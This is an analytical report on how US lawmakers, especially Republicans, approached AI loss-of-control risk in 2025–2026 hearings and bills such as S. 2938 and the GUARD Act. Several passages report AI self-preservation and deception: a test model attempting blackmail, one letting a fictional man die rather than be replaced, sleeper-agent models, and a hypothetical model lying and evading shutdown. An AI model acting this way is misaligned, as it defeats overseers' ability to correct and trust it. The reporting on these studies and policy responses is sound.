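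Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, described only one race. He thought the United States could lose it by letting fear slow the country down, or by carelessly allowing China to take its data and inventions. He did not mention superintelligence in his opening remarks. When a member asked him what mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI, he named overregulating and leaving everything to the free market.

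### Blackmail, red lines and *The Matrix*

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, gave the most theatrical warning. He played a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He described the army as a form of AGI, then turned immediately from the danger of losing control of AI to the danger of China controlling it, saying that China wanted to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us".

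Krishnamoorthi also said that no AI, "American AI or Chinese AI", should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced that he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act. During questions, he had Clark confirm that in another Anthropic experiment, an AI had let a fictional man die rather than be replaced by a different model.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail test and whether he should worry that his own computer "could turn on me" and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that this does not explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. He was right, because publishing a fault does not repair it.

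Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said Anthropic's researchers had shown that someone could build such a "sleeper agent". He said an Anthropic team would need about a month to check a single model for one, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to making the technical argument for loss of control. He said that programmers used to write each rule that software followed, whereas an AI system in effect writes its own. His understanding was that such systems would soon also do their own research and development, and would solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". AI systems doing their own research and development is the first step of the "rapid take-off" that Sacks would dismiss in August.

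This led Moran to ask how the United States could "harness" automated AI research while keeping China from doing so. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally attempts blackmail. Moran also asked what red line America could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall replied that engineers grow AI systems rather than build them and cannot open them up to see how they reason. In his view, the danger began when an AGI-level system could build its own successors. That line would apply equally to laboratories in San Francisco and Beijing. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and that "we have to win this race".

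Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether that could harm the whole world however careful America was. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. No other member stated this fear so directly. She had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she asked for written answers, but there are none in the transcript.

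Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted these remarks as a sign that lawmakers now took AGI and its risks seriously. The quotation ends just before Johnson explained why he felt urgency. He said that Beall had warned of a global crisis "if we lose this race", and concluded, "I get it. We have got to win."

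Beall had warned of a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, but Johnson had turned this into a warning about coming second. Johnson then asked whether data centres abroad were a risk and whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark compared safety to airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars, while Mahnken answered "Absolutely" to the question about slowing down.

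### Who asked about what

The count below covers members' questions to witnesses, both spoken and for the record, but not opening statements. A member counts under "loss of control" if at least one of their questions concerned AI that acts against the people responsible for it, escapes their control or builds its own successors. A member counts under "China only" if all their questions concerned American advantage over China or a threat from China. Members appear in the order they spoke.

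| Member | Subjects of questions | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | DeepSeek, chip sales, the AI that let a man die in a test | Loss of control |
| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling, Cold War export controls, foreign researchers | China only |
| Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | Other risks |
| LaHood (R) | Whether state AI laws would slow America in the race | China only |
| Dunn (R) | Blackmail, sleeper agents, mistakes Congress might make | Loss of control |
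| Moulton (D) | State laws, international limits on dangerous uses of AI | Other risks |
| Johnson (R) | Data centres abroad, safety against speed | China only |
| Torres (D) | Chips, energy, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence | Superintelligence as a prize |
| Hinson (R) | Allies, Anthropic's political ties, espionage | China only |
| Brown (D) | Jobs and training | Other risks |
| Nunn (R) | Cyberattacks, working with companies against China | China only |
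| Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets, infrastructure, loss of control by any state | Loss of control |
| Moran (R) | Electricity, automated AI research, a red line for China | Loss of control |
| Khanna (D) | Compulsory testing, jobs | Other risks |

Two of the seven Republicans and three of the seven Democrats asked about loss of control or superintelligence. The other five Republicans asked only about China. No Democrat asked only about China, though Ritchie Torres of New York came close. He wanted the country to pursue "AI dominance" with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and predicted that whoever reached superintelligence first would set the rules for everyone else.

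Three of these classifications could reasonably go the other way. Johnson said he was frightened, Seth Moulton asked about norms for the most dangerous uses of AI, and Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks on high-risk systems. Counting all three under loss of control would bring that group to three Republicans and four Democrats. Even on that generous count, most of the Republicans who spoke saw AI mainly as a contest with another country.

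### The September hearings

On 17 September, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on the future of AI, and the party pattern reversed. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she asked Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to define the "singularity". He said it was the point at which AI systems could build their own successors and nobody could predict the result. He expected something like it within the decade. When Mace asked what worried him most about reaching it, he answered, "That we lose control in some manner." He meant losing control either of the AI systems themselves or of powerful capabilities that spread faster than institutions could adapt.

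Mace treated superintelligence as a cybersecurity problem. She described an AI that could hack every electricity grid in the world at once, and mentioned stolen medical records. She also agreed with the industry's witness that a patchwork of state laws makes business very difficult, and later asked whether China was "our greatest threat". Like Moran, she worried about loss of control while still supporting most of the AI dominance agenda.

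Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, began by reading out the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He ended with Good's remark that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He left out the rest of Good's 1965 sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Burlison called AI one of his favourite topics and compared it to the tractor. Later, though, he asked how anyone could give an AI values when people cannot agree on their own, and Hammond told him this was an unsolved problem.

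A third Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, asked when the singularity would arrive and how superintelligence might help with energy. The fourth, Eli Crane of Arizona, was more concerned about what would happen to people whose education AI had made worthless. The two Democrats who spoke asked about jobs and bias. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, said she was "far more skeptical" of AGI and existential threats. By the rule used for the June hearing, Mace and Burlison would count under loss of control and no Democrat would.

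The next day, a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Darrell Issa of California considered whether Congress should override state AI laws. Republicans mostly attacked the patchwork of state laws, and California in particular. Democrats defended the right of injured people to sue under state law, and Jamie Raskin of Maryland quoted the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium. Members mainly discussed risks to start-ups, copyright holders and children.

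Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, complained in the House Judiciary Committee's published record, *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), that Congress keeps to familiar parts of the subject, such as energy and water. He said that AI might reach "escape velocity" once it could improve itself, and that "we only get one shot" at getting this right. He wanted more federal support for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), because he said companies have too little incentive to do it themselves.

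Kiley asked the witnesses no questions, but he gave the fullest Republican statement of the problem at any of these hearings. He used it to argue for a national framework. In his view, California's legislature struggled to build roads and dams and was the wrong body to regulate a technology that even its creators did not understand. He thus treated fear of superintelligence as a reason for preemption, the policy that the Senate's Republican rebels had resisted in June.

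Josh Hawley's Senate hearings were about harm that had already happened. On 16 September he chaired *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The witnesses were three parents, an expert from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a psychologist (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). One parent, Megan Garcia, had lost her 14-year-old son to suicide after a Character.AI chatbot sent him sexual messages and urged him to "come home" to it. She had already sued the company and Google.

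Katie Britt of Alabama, another Republican, called it "sick and twisted" that companies would allow "sensual" conversations with minors, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2025). Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded internal communications about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In July he had held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted books, including pirated ones, as training data, which put authors' property and income at risk.

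Both hearings were about protecting children and consumers, the same grounds on which Hawley had opposed the moratorium. Parents can object to a chatbot that encourages suicide, and novelists to piracy, without a theory of superintelligence.

### Fear of AI or fear of China?

Observers disagreed about how significant the June hearing was. Transformer described "a substantive focus on safety concerns" alongside the expected talk of beating China. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by thezvi, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". But thezvi himself thought most of it was rhetoric about democracy and winning, with some excellent questions.

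The transcript supports thezvi more, at least on the Republican side. Johnson treated fear of superintelligence as a reason to hurry, and Moran asked for a red line only for China. Ashley Hinson of Iowa was suspicious of the people giving the warnings and asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest at Anthropic, some of whose staff had worked for Open Philanthropy or the Biden administration. David Sacks made a similar complaint about AI safety funding a few months later.

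Dunn's and Kiley's concerns are harder to attribute to worry about China, since neither man relied on it to make his point. Dunn was worried about an American model on his own computer, and he rejected Clark's reassurance. Kiley called the question of which country leads "narrower" than whether AI would benefit humanity. But only five of the roughly 220 House Republicans (Dunn, Moran, Mace, Burlison and Kiley) raised loss of control or self-improving AI at the three hearings, and most of them had chosen to sit on committees that deal with technology or China.

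Support for export controls on chips doesn't show whether someone wants to beat China or fears superintelligence. People with either motive will support the controls, because a larger American lead also leaves more time for caution. Beall made this argument when he told Darin LaHood of Illinois that what mattered was each country's relative speed. Chip controls also let Republicans oppose the White House over sales to China without placing new demands on American AI developers.

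Krishnamoorthi wanted all AI, including American AI, held back until it was safe. Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk systems should face compulsory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early, and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. No Republican at the June hearing pressed Clark on compulsory checks. Hawley, whose own hearings had been about children and authors, took up the issue before the end of September by introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

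## What would the dissenters' bills require of AI developers?

The most demanding of the dissenters' 2025 bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would make companies that build the largest AI models join a federal testing programme before releasing them. The companies would not have to pass a test, but they would have to give the Secretary of Energy whatever the programme needed, including the model itself, or pay at least $1 million a day. Other bills with Republican authors would keep companion chatbots away from children, let injured people sue AI companies, make employers report layoffs, protect whistleblowers, and stop companies from training AI on people's work without permission. None of these bills had become law by August 2026. The chatbot bill had won twelve cosponsors and a unanimous committee vote, while S. 2938 had two cosponsors and had not advanced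 since Hawley introduced it.

### The duties in S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would apply to any AI system trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law.

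This makes it hard for an ambitious Secretary to extend the bill to small companies, but it also makes the threshold slow to change. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models until Congress added them.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including by taking steps to begin a training run. Developers would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary the materials needed to run it. These could include the model's source code, training data, design details, the software through which people use it, and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and code can run the model without its maker, but the bill has no rules on how the department should protect these materials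 from theft.

A developer that did not meet both duties could not deploy its system. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by releasing it, selling it or publishing it for free download. Internal use does not count.

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, which would offer standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red teams (testers who act as attackers) would try to get past the model's safeguards using methods at least as good as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain the system and plan for emergencies.

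Hawley's definition of an adverse AI incident covers both catastrophic risks and social and economic harms. It includes loss of control, the risk that an enemy of the United States will use AI as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

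"Loss-of-control scenario" is defined even more broadly. It covers a system that subverts its own shutdown, but also one that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Only the last of the definition's seven alternatives mentions harm to humanity. A customer-service chatbot that promised a refund against company policy would meet the definition, which seems absurd. This breadth matters little in a bill that uses the term only to decide what to test for, but a later law that used the same definition to decide which systems to shut down could apply to almost any of them.

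The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics: it can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and it might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The standard for ability is lower than usual, since matching people is enough, and many researchers would call such a system AGI. But a highly capable system that people could reliably control would not count, because the definition also requires the potential to escape control.

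Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. It would also assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. The programme would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

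The bill provides no new money for this work, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. If the department took its full 90 days to get started, it would have only about nine months to recruit expert testers, test the country's most advanced models and design a regulatory system for them.

Hawley said little about any of this when arguing for the bill. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, he warned that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal spoke of infrastructure, labour markets and products that companies had rushed out without basic testing. Neither senator mentions superintelligence in his quoted statement, although their bill defines it and proposes considering nationalising it.

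### One company, thirty days

Suppose the bill becomes law and a company called Prairie plans to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. Prairie becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to begin training. Its lawyers might dispute this, because a system is "advanced" only if it "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Prairie's model will not pass that threshold until a third of the way through training. The bill does not resolve this question. It also sets no grace period for the first 90 days, when there might be no programme for Prairie to join.

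Once training is finished, the Secretary asks for the code, the training data and the weights. Prairie sends the code and the data but keeps the weights, because it fears a foreign government will steal them from the department. Prairie is in violation from the day it misses the Secretary's deadline, even if nobody outside the company has used the model.

If Prairie refuses to comply for 30 days, it owes at least $1 million a day, or $30 million. The bill sets no maximum. If Prairie also sold access to the model throughout that time, it would also have broken the ban on deployment. The bill does not make clear whether two violations on the same day double the penalty, but if they do, the minimum would be $60 million. A start-up might not survive that. A very large company could perhaps afford $365 million a year to keep its information secret, though selling the model would still be illegal.

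On day 31 Prairie hands over the weights, and the daily fine stops. Government testers then find that the model lies about its abilities and tries to avoid shutdown. They report this formally and recommend ways to contain the model. Prairie reads the report and releases the model the next morning. The bill doesn't prevent this, because its ban on deployment depends on whether a developer has cooperated, not on what the tests found.

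Prairie might not even have to wait for the report, because the bill does not define "participate". A company could argue that it has participated once it has done everything the Secretary asked, though a strict Secretary could argue that it has not participated until the tests are complete.

### Is it a licence?

Opponents described the bill as much stricter than it is. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, said developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval before deployment", but the bill's text does not require approval. The announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the bill, was closer but still slightly overstated the requirements. In that announcement, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie wrote that developers would have to submit systems for testing before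 deployment, but the bill explicitly requires them only to participate and to supply materials on request.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. The bill has no approval step, but his argument is stronger than that suggests. The Secretary can request any materials necessary for the programme, with no deadline. A Secretary could therefore delay a model by repeatedly asking for more, because the company could not lawfully release it until it had answered. Still, this would be an abuse of a power to request information, and the bill gives the Secretary no express power to refuse a release. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

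Reason's first article accurately reported that the programme would recommend measures that might include nationalisation. The magazine's later survey of AI bills, *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, wrongly claimed that if the department thought various "adverse scenarios" probable enough, "it would be allowed to nationalize the technology". The phrase "adverse scenarios" does not appear in the bill, whose term is "adverse AI incident", and the department could only propose options. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could nationalise the technology.

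The objection about licensing is stronger. S. 2938 would not license anyone, but it would require the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year. Senators who voted for it would be asking for a licensing proposal, and someone would very likely then introduce one. The blog Chemical Facility Security News made this case more carefully than Reason did. It acknowledged that the department would get no power to regulate, but called the disclosure duties and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. That prediction is too strong for a programme with an expiry date and no money, but the bill would make regulation more likely.

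Reason objected on economic grounds that the bill would take up time and resources companies could otherwise spend on maintaining American AI dominance, but its article doesn't estimate the cost. Copying files a company already has should be inexpensive. The main drawbacks would be delay, or the loss of a valuable secret if someone stole the weights. A Republican who cares most about China could reasonably worry about that theft, since the bill would put copies of America's best models in a second place.

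MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, and its governance team liked the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called it "an exciting step" and praised it for taking superintelligence seriously, requiring disclosure before deployment and making Congress consider a permanent system. The post also welcomed the precedent of imposing even small burdens on AI development. Reason largely agreed about where the bill might lead, but feared that result.

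MIRI criticized the bill for leaving out international coordination, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. MIRI is right about the omission, since the text mentions other countries only as possible enemies. MIRI also objected that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. This is only partly right. The bill covers developers starting a training run, and the Secretary may ask for materials at any time, so the government could demand information about a model the company never intended to release. But a company would not have to announce a training run or wait for permission, and the Secretary cannot easily ask about a model whose existence is secret.

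Before deployment, developers would have to disclose only the information the Secretary requested, so MIRI also overstated the requirement when it described it as covering "essentially all information about the system". A Secretary who shared Trump's preference for light regulation could request very little, publish a mild plan after 360 days and still comply with the letter of the law. The bill's supporters and opponents both assumed an energetic regulator, but Trump had little reason to appoint one.

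### Children, lawsuits, layoffs and data

The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering anyone under 18 an AI companion, meaning a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The bill would also make it a crime for companies to let chatbots draw minors into sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm.

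The original bill covered more than companion chatbots. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, it would have required every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age, with existing accounts frozen until they did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Reason that this could link "every chatbot interaction" to a person's verified identity. The Senate Judiciary Committee responded to some of these complaints when it amended the bill on 30 April 2026. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the committee limited age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. It also removed language that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that risked sexual conversations with minors, and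 raised the criminal fine to $250,000 per offence.

The committee then approved the bill 22 to 0, with parents of dead and injured children in the room. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". According to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the amended bill was narrower but still found important definitions unclear.

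The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue in federal court if a developer failed to take reasonable care and somebody suffered harm, including psychological harm. Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois was its lead author and Hawley was his only cosponsor. In its survey, Reason objected that Hawley would never hold a gunmaker liable for a murder. That comparison is fair when a criminal uses an AI model to commit fraud, but much less fair for the chatbot that urged Megan Garcia's son to "come home" to it, because nobody misused that product. Republican Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming took the opposite approach with the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from civil suits if they met certain conditions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

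The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley wrote with Democrat Mark Warner of Virginia, would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The department would publish the totals. An insurer that replaced its clerks with software would have to report the layoffs, but the company that sold it the software would report only on its own staff.

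Employers would have to decide which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, a phrase Reason rightly called ambiguous. A company could blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or blame a weak market for cuts that AI made possible. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a broader version, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. According to American Action Forum, it would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and would authorise about $53.5 million for data and forecasts. By contrast, S. 2938 included no money for testing whether anyone could control the most powerful AI systems.

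The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, would forbid employers to punish workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who praised the administration's testing centre, leads the House version. The bill could complement S. 2938, since the Energy Secretary is more likely to ask about a secret model if an employee can safely reveal that it exists. Grassley's bill would not require companies to disclose anything, which may help explain why industry-friendly Republicans can support it.

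Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act was meant to protect people such as novelists and songwriters, rather than to address superintelligence. It would forbid companies to train AI on copyrighted material without the owner's permission, even if they had bought it legally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court had found that Anthropic did not break copyright law by training on books it had acquired legally, but the court did not extend that finding to pirated copies. Reason argued that the bill would "cripple" AI developers. It could well slow the largest companies more than S. 2938 would, because asking millions of authors for permission is much harder than sending files to one department.

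His toughest proposal on China was a separate bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would bar American developers from advancing AI in China and ban trade in AI technology between the two countries, according to Steptoe. The bill would constrain American companies, but its purpose is to help the United States compete with China.

### Twelve cosponsors and two

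The table gives each bill's main ground of dissent and its Senate support. The cosponsors and status of S. 2938 are as of June 2026 and come from *S. 2938*, a page on the legislative tracking site Legisletter. The other cosponsors come from Reason's April 2026 survey. The later statuses come from Steptoe's list of 3 August 2026, which names only the lead sponsors of Grassley's bill and includes one enacted AI law, the Take It Down Act on sexual images.

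| Bill and lead sponsor | Main ground | Republican cosponsors | Democratic cosponsors | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley (R) | Catastrophic risk, with jobs | 1: Blackburn | 1: Blumenthal | In the Commerce Committee, no action by June 2026 |
| GUARD Act, Hawley (R) | Children and consumers | 4: Britt, Cotton, Lankford, Lee | 8: Blumenthal, Cortez Masto, Gallego, Hassan, Kelly, Murphy, Warner, Welch | Approved 22–0 in committee in April 2026, not enacted by August |
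| AI LEAD Act, Durbin (D) | Children and consumers | 1: Hawley | None | Introduced, no further by August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, Hawley (R) | Jobs | None | 2: Kaine, Warner | Introduced, no further by August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Grassley (R) | Consumers and catastrophic risk | Not listed | Not listed | Introduced, no further by August 2026 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, Hawley (R) | Consumers and creators | None | 2: Blumenthal, Welch | Not enacted by August 2026 |

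By the autumn, Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI" while the states passed laws of their own, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), published on 29 October.

S. 2938 began with no Republican cosponsor, as the American Institute of Physics page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* recorded in November 2025. Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. She sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, which might give her enough influence to get the bill considered, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Three months later, the committee had not acted on the bill.

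Cosponsoring a bill is easy for a senator, but only one Republican besides Hawley cosponsored S. 2938, the bill about loss of control, while four cosponsored the GUARD Act, the bill about children. That is probably good evidence that Republican senators care more about chatbots than about superintelligence. But the gap was even wider among Democrats, at eight to one, and it would be strange to conclude that they were less worried about catastrophic risk than Republicans. Part of the gap must come from the bills themselves. Parents had testified about the deaths of their children, and a senator could support the GUARD Act without any opinion on what AI might be able to do in five years. Supporting S. 2938 meant agreeing to give one department access to the industry's most valuable secrets.

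Hawley sits on the Judiciary Committee, which took up the GUARD Act, but not on the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 went. According to Legisletter, Blackburn was the only one of the Commerce Committee's 28 members, 15 of them Republicans, who had signed on to S. 2938 by June 2026.

Ted Cruz, the moratorium's author in the Senate, chairs that committee and largely controls which bills it considers. In September 2025, shortly before Hawley introduced S. 2938, Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. Hawley's bill would do nearly the opposite by making AI developers answer to the government before releasing a model.

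Yet Cruz supported some AI legislation. He sponsored the Take It Down Act in the Senate, and Trump signed it in May 2025. He voted for the GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee, but told colleagues it needed more work and that same week introduced a rival bill that would require family accounts for young children and parental consent for teenagers, according to Newsmax and American Action Forum.

Republicans disagreed about how much to demand of developers even on child safety. The House passed an online-safety package on 29 June 2026 that included a bill by Indiana Republican Erin Houchin. According to Steptoe, her bill would make chatbot providers tell minors that they are talking to an AI system and not to a licensed professional. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had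 called the House package "toothless".

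## Why do populist conservatives oppose rapid AI development?

Populist conservatives oppose rapid AI development because they believe it will take working people's jobs, harm children, hand power to a few hostile companies, serve a "transhumanist" ambition to remake human beings, and perhaps produce a superintelligence that nobody can control. The harm to children is already happening, while the danger from superintelligence depends on systems that nobody has built. In 2025 Steve Bannon and his allies mostly issued warnings and fought federal preemption. By May 2026 they wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release, a stricter rule than the one in Hawley's testing bill.

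### A conference against Big Tech

Speakers made all five arguments in September 2025 at NatCon 5, the National Conservatism conference in Washington. The conference brings together politicians, officials, academics and activists from the nationalist and religious right, and Vance had attended several times. According to Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, nearly half of the panels were explicitly about technology. Almost all the speakers distrusted the industry, but some thought AI could do good if directed properly, while others thought developing it further would be "civilizational suicide".

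The sharpest exchange came on the first day, between Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and government agencies. Miller had already told one panel to treat AI developers "as betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". At a session on heroism that afternoon, Sankar compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. He said its people were secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment, planned to keep everyone on state payments, and saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main one.

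Sankar conceded that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI, but he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future. He described AI as a tool for hard-working Americans and a "uniquely American phenomenon" that could promote the country's values.

Miller's charge was too sweeping, since an executive who predicts mass unemployment doesn't necessarily want it. Sankar answered by defending the values that Americans could bring to AI, but if people could not control a superintelligence, its makers' patriotism would hardly help.

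### Jobs, children and company power

Populist conservatives oppose rapid AI development partly because AI companies aim to build systems that can do most paid work. They expect the new jobs to be too few or too poor to replace the old ones. They also value work for more than the wage, believing that people who cannot support a family have lost their independence and that state payments would not restore it. Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene are the best-known advocates of this view, but Hawley made the fullest case for it at NatCon. He pointed to the country's 3.5 million truckers and to one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He asked whether displaced workers would end up "sweeping floors at a data center".

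The available evidence fits office workers better than truckers. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), an essay in the traditionalist conservative magazine *Chronicles*, mainly cites a finding by the research firm Revelio Labs that postings for entry-level jobs had fallen by about 35 per cent since January 2023. The essay also mentions an analysis of 183 firms that predicted the worst market for new graduates since the first year of the pandemic. Many of the young people in these figures have degrees. They are not the farmers and assembly-line workers whom Hawley described as the victims.

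Sacks had already called predictions of mass job loss overhyped. Jon Stokes, who co-founded a company that makes AI writing tools, answered them in more detail in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He argued that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic profit from these predictions because they lead investors to believe the companies could one day receive much of the money that employers worldwide now spend on wages. He blamed most of the technology industry's layoffs so far on overhiring when interest rates were near zero.

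Stokes also wrote that his company had stopped hiring all but the most senior programmers because AI now did the work of whole teams of junior ones. He expected AI to take many low-level office and customer-service jobs within a few years, but not all jobs. His testimony supports the populists' concerns about entry-level work but casts doubt on the larger forecasts they borrow from AI executives.

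Some conservatives looked for remedies. Michael Toscano, the family-policy campaigner who had proposed a White House working group, urged conservatives to learn from labour unions because of their long experience with new machines. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's team, started a $10 million project on policies for workers affected by AI, according to Mint.

Family-policy groups argue that children cannot judge what a chatbot is doing to them and that parents cannot supervise every conversation. They want the law to set limits, as it does for alcohol and driving. Hawley told NatCon that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) reports that the pro-family coalition was also worried about suicides and pornographic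 deepfakes. The reporter, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, expected the whole country to sympathise because people had already watched social media harm children.

Officials said the US had to develop AI quickly to beat China and grow the economy. Toscano thought this amounted to asking parents to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren".

The industry replied that no new laws were necessary. A technology lobbyist quoted by Mint said that state laws on child safety, consumer rights, fraud and cybersecurity already covered crimes committed with AI. But existing law allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI only after her son had died, and family groups want rules that apply before a product reaches a child. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who also spoke at NatCon, told Nguyen that people could have a reasonable discussion about safer chatbots, but not with someone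 whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". That description is fair to Miller's speech but much less fair to the parents and family groups who supported the GUARD Act, a bill that lists specific things companies may not do.

Bannon calls the concentration of power "techno-feudalism" because he fears that a handful of companies will control the AI everyone else needs, as feudal lords controlled the land peasants needed to live on. Many conservatives expect the companies to use that power to censor them. Ball traced their anger to years in which platforms banned conservative users, cut off their advertising income and labelled their posts as misinformation. He thought they had long been right to suspect the industry of colluding to silence them. Jay Bhattacharya, Trump's appointee to lead the National Institutes of Health, told NatCon that censorship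 by technology companies had set back science.

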